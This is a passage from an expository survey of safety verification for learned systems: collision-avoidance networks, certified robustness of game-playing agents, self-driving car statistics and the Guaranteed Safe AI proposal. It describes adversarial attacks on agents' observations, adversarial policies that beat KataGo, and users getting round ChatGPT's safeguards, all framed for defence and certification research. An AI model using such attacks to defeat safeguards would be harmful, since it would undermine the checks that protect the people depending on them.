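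The intruder may also turn. At 1,000 feet per second, a weak turn lasting 10 seconds takes it 1,300 feet off its assumed path, far more than the 500 feet that define a near collision. No system can guarantee safety against every manoeuvre, because a faster intruder that tries to collide will succeed. A useful guarantee must therefore assume a limit on how the intruder can move, just as the guarantee for the learning drone assumes a limit on the wind.

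Another limitation is that Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole danger zone between checks. They note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. An earlier method they review can account for delayed responses, inexact turns and sensor error, but its developers applied it to a simpler system with both aircraft's speeds fixed, and the analysis took 227 processor-hours.

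The collisions that Bak and Tran found depend less on these assumptions than the proof does. A system that must work in all conditions must also work in ideal ones, so a failure in ideal conditions refutes a claim of safety.

### A robot policy checked after training

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined a constraint during training with verification afterwards. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal among eight obstacles. Training limited the average number of steps the robot took within half a metre of an obstacle in the worst 10% of episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

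After training, a verification tool called POLAR computed bounds on the speed and turning rate that the network could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. He and colleagues then tried nine combinations of speed and turning rate within these bounds. A state passed if none led to a collision before the next decision. Only the bounds are proved, and they state that the collision check is a sampled test, not a proof of closed-loop safety. POLAR also requires small networks, so they used only 26 neurons per hidden layer.

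The check revealed differences that average cost did not. RCPO, which penalises average cost, had a lower average cost than the new method (1.17 compared with 1.52), but fewer of its states passed (97.4% compared with 99.1%) and it collided more often (4.0% compared with 1.7%).

On a physical robot, however, the new method's collision rate rose to 8.0%, while the share of states that passed was 99.2%, almost the same as in simulation. The collisions suggest that the safety margins do not carry over to the real world, although He and colleagues take the stable share as evidence that they do. Even in simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of states passed. A robot spends most of its time in no immediate danger, so most states can pass even if it fails in the few moments that determine whether it crashes.

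### Standards for certified aircraft

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), predates the use of neural networks in aircraft. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), specialists from companies including Airbus, Safran and Thales examined what machine learning would change. They identified two basic differences from ordinary software: data, rather than instructions, largely determine a learned component's behaviour, and learning involves chance. The paper is not an official standard, but some of the specialists also worked in WG-114, then a new working group at EUROCAE, the European organisation for civil aviation equipment.

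The white paper covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. This would include the ACAS Xu networks, which learned from a finished table, but not a policy that learns by trial and error. The main challenges it lists include specifying what the system should do, obtaining representative data and verifying the result. The first two are easier for ACAS Xu because the table gives a correct answer for every state it contains, but the collisions show that verification remains hard.

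Manufacturers have begun to test formal verification on their own networks. Ladner and colleagues list a 2023 report on the subject by Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European aviation safety regulator. Collins also gave the competition three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, and in 2026 seven tools solved all 62 problems about them. For networks that control an aircraft, Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding step in the finished system. This usually reduces performance slightly, but the network would then behave like a large lookup table that a program can check exhaustively.

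## Game-playing agents with corrupted observations

The safety proof for the restricted ACAS Xu system did not cover sensor errors, which can be accidental or deliberate, as when an attacker tampers with a camera image. Researchers have studied such errors mainly in video games and simple control tasks, where they can easily run a policy thousands of times.

### An attacker with a budget

At each step t, the policy receives the true observation plus an alteration εₜ. The alteration doesn't touch the true state, which changes only through the actions that the policy takes. In the intensive-care study, by contrast, the transition probabilities were uncertain and the observations were exact. The attacker tries to minimise the return, subject to

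√( ‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ B,

where ‖εₜ‖ is the length of the alteration as a vector and B is the budget. A policy is robust to observation error at level B if its expected return stays above a stated bound whatever the attacker does within this budget.

With B = 1, the attacker can make one alteration of length 1 or a hundred of length 0.1. It can also watch the game and wait for the right moment, which in the Atari game Pong is when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. Some researchers instead limit each alteration separately. A limit of 0.01 per step allows a total of 0.01 × √500, or about 0.22, over 500 steps.

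### Unchanged actions or a guaranteed return

One kind of certificate guarantees that no permitted change to the observation alters the policy's action at a given step. If this holds at every step, the game proceeds as it would without the attack, so the return is the same. But if it fails at even one step, a different action can lead to states that nobody has checked, and the certificates no longer bound the return.

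Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, computed such certificates for agents that use a neural network to estimate the return from each action. They averaged the estimates over many noisy copies of the observation and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, the action cannot change as long as the alteration is shorter than

r = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ),

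where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With averages of 0.7 and 0.4 and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.039.

The rescaling requires the highest and lowest values the network can produce, which Wu and colleagues estimated from sampled games. In an example from *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024), the same two averages yield r = 0.086 if the values range from −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if they range from −10 to 10. A sample that misses the extreme values therefore makes the certificate too optimistic. Sun, Gao and Weng instead use the share of noisy copies in which each action ranks highest, because these shares always lie between 0 and 1.

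In Pong, r rose and fell in a regular cycle. It was large when the ball was flying towards the agent and small when the ball had just set off towards the opponent or had left the screen, so the guarantee was weakest when the agent's action mattered least. A certificate that requires every action to stay the same can fail because of these steps, even if changing the actions there would barely affect the score. This is a good reason to certify the return directly.

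### Randomised smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding noise on purpose. Before each decision, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the observation, and the policy acts on the result. The designer runs this noisy agent for many games without an attacker, counts the successes, and computes a lower confidence bound p on the probability of success. Under any attack with budget B, the probability of success is then at least

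Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

Suppose p is 90% and the budget is half the noise level, so B/σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, the bound is Φ(0.78), or about 78%. It falls to 61% if the budget equals the noise level and to 24% if it is twice the noise level. To keep the 78% bound against an attacker with twice the budget, the designer has to double the noise, and the agent must still win 90% of its games at the higher noise level.

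If the agent wins all 10,000 test games, p is 99.97% at 95% confidence, but the guaranteed probability of success still drops below 50% once the budget exceeds about 3.4σ.

The bound is easiest to derive for a game with one step. Without an attack, the noise is Gaussian and centred on zero, and a set of noise values with total probability p leads to success. An alteration of length B moves the centre by B. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the set that loses the most probability, among sets with probability p, consists of all values below a cut-off in the direction of the move. This cut-off is σΦ⁻¹(p), and the probability of landing below it after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

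Longer games are harder to analyse because the agent's actions can reveal something about the earlier noise, and the attacker can adapt later alterations to it. The sum of the noise and alterations is then no longer Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds. In the worst case over all games and policies, adapting is no better for the attacker than using the whole budget on the first observation. *CROP* has a similar bound, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to an attacker who adapts.

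The bound is also the best possible based only on p, B and σ. In a one-step game that the agent wins whenever the first number it observes is below a cut-off, an attacker can reduce the probability of success to exactly the bound.

For games with scores, the designer applies the bound to the probability of exceeding each possible score and combines the results into a bound on the expected score. With 10,000 games, the margin for sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

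The method only requires running the agent, so it avoids the case splitting used to verify the ACAS Xu networks and works on networks that read whole images. But the certificate covers only the environment where the test games were played.

### Early results in games

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving a weak car up a hill, crossing a busy road (Freeway), and Pong, which they stopped after the first goal. In Pong and Cartpole, the noisy agents' certified average return against any attacker within the budget was higher than what undefended agents achieved against one actual attack. The noisy agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

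The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has scored 21 goals. The bound accounts for games in which a single alteration ruins all later rewards, but rounds of Pong are almost independent of each other. If spoiling one round requires an alteration of length b, spoiling all 21 requires a total length of b√21, or about 4.6b. Certifying against an alteration that large requires 4.6 times as much noise, which is more than the agent can tolerate.

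Wu and colleagues also bounded the return by search. Their method follows every sequence of actions that an attacker could force and takes the lowest return as the bound. For some agents, the bound exactly matched the return under an actual attack over a wide range of attack strengths. The method requires a deterministic game and covers only one starting position. In the worst case, the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. Some searches took four to five days, and the team limited the search to 10 steps for Cartpole and a driving task.

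How much noise an agent could tolerate depended on the game and the training method. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, three agents trained for robustness played Freeway without any loss at σ = 4, while the best value for a standard agent was about 0.1. In Pong, almost all agents needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03.

### The price of the noise

Sun and colleagues measured how much the noise reduces agents' performance in the Atari games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. The table gives average rewards, scaled so that a standard agent scores 1. The attack could change each input by up to 0.05.

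| Agent | No noise, no attack | Noise, no attack | No noise, attack | Noise, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.000 | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SADQN (robust training) | 0.949 | 0.345 | 0.185 | 0.227 |
| RadialDQN (robust training) | 0.926 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| S-DQN | – | 0.989 | – | 0.377 |
| S-DQN with RadialDQN | – | 0.929 | – | 0.735 |

In the first three rows, adding noise reduced the agents' reward by more than half and barely helped under attack. Sun and colleagues added the noise only after training, whereas Kumar and colleagues also trained with it, so these figures probably overstate the unavoidable loss. Sun and colleagues' own method, S-DQN, trains a second network to remove the noise before the policy receives the observation, which recovers almost all of the lost reward.

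They also found that earlier tests had used weak attacks. A standard attack lowered S-DQN's score in Freeway only from 34 to 32, but an attack designed with the noise in mind lowered it to 6.6. A high score under attack may only mean that nobody has found a stronger attack yet. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack within the budget.

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train agents specifically to improve their certificates. Their method widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so a small alteration is less likely to reverse their order. In one version of Cartpole, this doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains in Atari games were smaller.

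### Certificates for risk-averse goals

These certificates bound the mean return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends them to entropic risk, which gives low returns more weight.

Suppose a win is worth 100 points and a loss 0, and the agent wins 90% of its games. If an attack lowers this to 78%, the mean score falls by 12 points, from 90 to 78. The entropic risk measure with λ = 0.01 falls by 16, from 84 to 68. Because the game has only two outcomes, the bound on the probability of winning is enough to calculate the risk measure.

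For games with many possible scores, Li and colleagues use an approach from *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which certified the mean. It considers every probability distribution over game histories within a certain distance of the distribution without an attack, and takes the worst. For an attacker whose changes add up to at most B in absolute value, the probability of any event can shift by at most

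2Φ( B/(2σ) ) − 1,

which is about 20 percentage points when B is half of σ. The search for the worst distribution then reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which a program can solve using sampled games.

The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' theorem removes this assumption, at least for the limit above. An event that has probability p without an attack still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under any attack within the budget, and the largest possible drop over all p is 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1.

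Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for large budgets, even when the certificate concerned only the mean. In a simulated Moon landing, the bounds rose as the training λ increased from 0.3 to 0.7, then fell at 0.8.

Li and colleagues explain this pattern using the example of a machine that wears out over time. Maintenance costs 2, or 5 if the machine has broken down. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision. But an extremely risk-averse policy makes many unnecessary repairs.

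Even a risk-averse bound on the return combines safety with efficiency. In the talk *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Vorobeychik argues that attacks often threaten safety itself, which depends on the true state, not the image the policy receives. The proposed method assumes the true state is known during training, as in a simulator, and certifies that a policy stays safe when an attacker alters its inputs.

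### An attack with legal moves

All of these certificates cover only observations that differ from the truth by up to a set limit. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, lost to opponents that did not alter its observations.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. Their strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

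KataGo's observations showed every stone in its true position, so the alterations had length zero. With B = 0, the smoothing bound is p, the success rate in the test games. If KataGo won 99% of its test games against ordinary opponents, a certificate of about 99% would be correct for those opponents but would guarantee nothing against this opponent. A new opponent is a distribution shift in the environment because it changes how the game responds to KataGo's moves. An uncertainty set could in principle include every legal opponent strategy, but finding the best worst-case policy would then amount to solving Go.

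Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained to resist their attack still misjudged groups of stones that form a ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks exploited the same weakness.

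## Statistical evidence for self-driving cars

Like KataGo, a self-driving car can do well in ordinary conditions for millions of miles and then fail in a situation its developers never saw.

Safety for a self-driving car can be defined as having a lower accident rate than human drivers, or as never causing a crash as long as other road users keep to stated limits, such as on how hard they brake. The accident rate reflects everything that happens on the road, including faults nobody foresaw, but measuring it takes an enormous amount of driving. Engineers can prove on paper that a car meets the second definition, but the proof assumes that other drivers keep to the limits and that the car's sensors work.

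### 275 million miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, independently of all other miles. It then completes n miles without one with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the failure rate is below F, this probability must be at most 1 − C, which requires

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − F).

In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For C = 95%, the formula's numerator is −3.00 and its denominator is −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so n is about 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reported this result. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The same formula gave the 59 fast runs that certify a tipping rate of at most 5% for the cart on the ramp.

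A single death during the test raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million. Many cars that are safer than a human driver would also fail. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

Small improvements take far longer to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this. Their formula approximates the number of deaths with a normal distribution, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car that is 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed even if nobody dies. An exact calculation gives about 578 million.

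Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate is below the human rate. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety with respect to deaths by test-driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

### Waymo's record

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It drove these miles while running a ride-hailing service, so they do not refute Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published rates. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human rate.

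| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Police reports miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%.

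Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not mean that Waymo beats a sober driver in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews an insurance claims analysis, covering 25.3 million miles, that partly addresses this. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent vehicles with modern driver assistance.

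The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same areas. The interval around that reduction, roughly 59% to 75%, accounts for chance but not for mistakes in judging the reports.

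The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark by district. A single percentage therefore means little without a definition of what it compares.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

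### Making dangerous moments common

Testers can reduce the mileage they need by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose another driver runs a red light at one crossing in 100,000, and the self-driving car fails to avoid the collision one time in 100. The crash probability is then one in 10 million per crossing. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, or 960 million simulated crossings if drivers run red lights only as often as they do in reality.

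If the simulator makes the other driver run the light half the time, one crossing in 200 ends in a crash, so observing 96 crashes takes 19,200 crossings. The program weights each crash by 0.00001/0.5, the ratio of the real frequency to the simulated one, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The insulin study also used importance sampling, but here the tester changes the behaviour of the traffic instead of the policy.

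Real traffic is harder because a drive contains thousands of decisions by many road users. If the simulator alters them all, the ratios are multiplied together and a few drives dominate the average. In 2023, Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan addressed this by training the surrounding vehicles with reinforcement learning to create dangerous situations. According to Mcity, the university's test facility, they removed long stretches of normal driving from the training data and kept the moments that required action. Altering only the critical decisions leaves most of the ratios equal to 1.

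"Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" describes tests of a real car on highway and urban tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The paper's method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing.

The Michigan group has since assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They report that it demonstrated 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, ordinary driving would produce 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles. Accelerated testing matters most for good systems, whose crashes are too rare to measure in ordinary driving.

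The result still depends on the traffic model. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, however many crossings the program simulates.

### A safe following distance

In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed the conditional definition under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It sets rules for each kind of encounter, and the simplest concerns a car that follows another. The minimum gap is

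d = v t + ½ a t² + (v + a t)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the follower's speed, w the leader's speed and t the follower's response time. During that time the follower may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than B.

Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 m/s. The follower takes 0.5 s to respond, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it travels 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before braking, then needs another 55.1 m to stop. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the gap must be about 40 m. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m, and the required gap grows to about 45 m.

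A car that leaves a gap of only 40 m, assuming that the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², could hit it at about 6 m/s if it brakes at 10 m/s². Under RSS, the following car would not be at fault, because the leader braked harder than the assumed maximum. If the leader runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the follower needs a gap of 65 m. Always assuming that the leader could stop this suddenly would make the rule safer, but it would also slow traffic and leave gaps that other drivers would move into.

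The definition also ignores crashes that other drivers cause. Waymo's accident figures count crashes regardless of fault, and 88 of its 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A car that often brakes abruptly could satisfy RSS and still have many accidents, while a car could follow too closely for years without a crash.

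Proving RSS doesn't require hundreds of millions of test miles, but RSS applies only if the car detects the vehicle in front. Mobileye proposed using separate sensing systems, such as one with cameras and another with radar and lidar. If each misses one vehicle in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in 100 million, so engineers can test each system on about 30,000 vehicles instead of testing the pair on 300 million.

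Fog can make the two systems' errors correlated. Suppose it is foggy 1% of the time, and each system misses one vehicle in 100 in fog and none in clear weather. Each still misses one in 10,000 overall. But even if their errors in fog are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million, which is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming their errors are independent overall.

### Choosing limits from data

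Engineers can set a limit, such as the lead vehicle's maximum braking, from recorded emergency stops. If they record 59 stops and use the hardest braking among them as the limit, they can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future stops will exceed it. The calculation is the same as for the cart's 59 fast runs.

The scenario approach extends this to more complicated designs. The engineer collects N scenarios and picks the cheapest design that works in all of them. If the problem is convex and has k adjustable numbers, the probability that the chosen design fails in more than a fraction ε of future scenarios is at most

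Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. With one adjustable number this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, as before. With two, the engineer needs 93 scenarios instead of 59 for the same guarantee, because the design has more freedom to fit the sample.

The same data therefore both select and certify the design, whereas the insulin algorithm usually held some data back for the test. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several requirements at once, such as a safe gap and a comfortable ride, and bounds the probability that a design violates any of them. The method also covers many non-convex problems. It requires that a new scenario change the design if and only if the design doesn't already handle that scenario.

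The scenarios must be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, but nobody needs to know what that distribution is. For example, fifty-nine stops by one lorry on one hill would not meet this requirement.

Conformal prediction puts an error margin around a prediction. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and engineers have measured its error for 99 other pedestrians. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the error for the new pedestrian is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 measured errors. If that measured error is 0.8 m, the car can keep clear of a circle with this radius around the predicted position.

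The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence, and it holds however inaccurate the network is, although a bad network produces a large circle. But the 95% is an average over all pedestrians. If 90% of them are adults, the circle could contain 99% of adults and only 60% of children. Stricter targets also require more data, and a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 measured prediction errors. Exchangeability can also fail once the car acts on the prediction, because a pedestrian may react to the car's new path.

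### Testing a policy without opening it

A buyer of driving software may receive only a closed program, called a policy, that takes in observations and returns actions. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose an acceptance test for such policies and try it on simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium. They run each policy for 10,000 episodes and count an episode as a failure if the robot does not finish its task or its safety cost exceeds 100.

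From the number of failures k, they compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is only δ. With no failures, this reduces to Kalra and Paddock's formula. A policy passes if the bound is at most 5%. The 90% confidence level applies jointly to all the noise settings in a test.

Only 2 of the 12 policies passed without added noise. A third policy failed in 4.6% of episodes, but it was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. Counting both task failures and cost-limit violations also showed that a four-legged robot completed its task in more than 98% of episodes but exceeded the cost limit in almost all of them.

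One of the two successful policies steered a simple robot to a goal. It still passed when the testers added noise to its actions, but it failed in 68% of episodes when they also added noise to its observations.

A second certificate, for the average reward, was useless because its margin was about 300 points and the policies earned less than 30. The margin was this large because the certificate used Hoeffding's inequality with a very wide range of possible rewards.

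These bounds require independent episodes, which GS and colleagues ensure by resetting the simulator each time. Nobody can reset the weather or traffic between a real car's trips, so those trips may not be independent. GS and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a real deployment.

### Updates, new cities and simulators

Failure-free miles are evidence about the software version that drove them. The commentary *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that without a massive fleet, no fixed version will be tested for hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so even at that pace it would need about 16 months without a software update to reach 275 million.

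Waymo pools data from all its software versions. This is reasonable if updates mostly improve the software, but it can hide a bad one. If the latest version had driven 10 million miles with twice the usual injury rate, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

Updating a network that predicts pedestrians' movements invalidates its conformal margin, because the margin was calculated from the old network's errors. Recordings of how hard other drivers brake remain useful after an update, unless the new software makes those drivers behave differently.

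Moving to a new city changes the distribution of driving conditions for all these methods. On Waymo's routes, human drivers have 0.10 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so the data provide no direct evidence about driving in snow.

If no event's probability differs by more than η between the old and new conditions, a certificate weakens by at most η, so a 95% guarantee with η = 2% becomes a 93% guarantee. But if the certified failure probability is one in 100 million, a difference of one in a million could make failures about 100 times as likely. Showing that two cities, or a simulator and the real world, differ by so little would be at least as hard as measuring the crash rate directly.

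*Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella, Rosolia and Ames, 2021) uses a different measure of the gap between a simulator and reality, the largest separation between the real and simulated paths. Suppose a simulated car's closest distance to any obstacle averages at least 3 m in every test situation. If the largest separation between the paths averages at most 0.8 m, the real car's closest distance must average at least 2.2 m. Because the average can be high even when some runs end in collisions, the final bound also subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.

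The algorithm looks for the worst situations by repeatedly testing where the estimated value plus its uncertainty is highest. It assumes that results vary smoothly between situations, so it could miss a sudden failure in a narrow range of conditions. Measuring the gap between the simulator and the real system also requires some runs of the real system. The experiment used a noisier Segway simulator in place of a real Segway.

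## A proposal for AI systems with quantitative guarantees: Guaranteed Safe AI

Driving records and simulated tests support claims only about conditions like those they cover. Nobody can list in advance all the conditions an AI system will meet if it works in many domains, and widespread use of the system will itself change them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) therefore argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful AI. It points out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes following civil engineering instead. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

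### A model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI combines a world model of how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification. Formally, the world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, much like an uncertainty set. The specification ψ assigns each policy π and model m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a serious accident. The verifier calculates or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, for example below one in a million.

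The permitted range should ideally come from public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the danger. How developers built the AI system doesn't matter, so it can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues aim to apply this three-part structure to very capable, general systems, and they add a scale for grading each part. They do not claim that the structure is new, and the safe set for the learning drone already fits it.

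| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
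| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that searches for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A proof about a network's outputs alone, like the simpler ones for ACAS Xu, needs no world model, but it cannot show that two aircraft stay apart. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above, where level 8 is a search with a formula for how much of the state space it has not yet covered.

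### Screening an order for DNA

One proposed example is a system that decides whether a laboratory may synthesise a given DNA sequence. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and to accept those that benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the verifier must show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. If the limit were one in a million and laboratories placed a million orders a year, up to one harmful order a year could be expected to pass, so the limit is a decision for society as well as for engineers.

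A neural network trained to predict which sequences are dangerous would be a level 1 world model, a black-box simulator. Even a verifier that made no errors could certify a dangerous sequence if the network wrongly predicted that it was safe. A level 3 model would require biologists to audit every causal link in it, which is far beyond what they can do today for an unfamiliar sequence.

A much narrower version, which Dalrymple and colleagues list among the easier early targets, is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof needs a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but hardly any biology. The guarantee would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

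General specifications are difficult even before anyone tries to verify them. Under the proposal's tentative definition of harm, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another treatment would have led to 0.9. The recommendation was harmful if the default is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6, and whoever builds the model chooses the default. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly", a challenge.

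### Why the world model dominates

Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of failure under the world model is at most one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model does not cover reality. If the model doesn't cover reality, the proof says nothing, so the overall bound is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 1.0001%.

A proof a thousand times as strong would still leave the bound on the risk at 1%, but halving the doubt about the model would halve the bound. The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, but the proof can't show that. To support a claim of one in a million, someone would have to put the chance that the model is wrong at about one in a million or less.

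Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, with an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 90% after 100 seconds and 37% after 17 minutes.

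The proposal includes several ways to limit the damage. One is to over-approximate what could happen, especially where people are involved. The model includes everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks the system against all of it. For example, a pedestrian who can move at up to 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 m after two seconds. A car that stays out of that circle doesn't need to predict the pedestrian's intentions, but it may never get through a crowded street.

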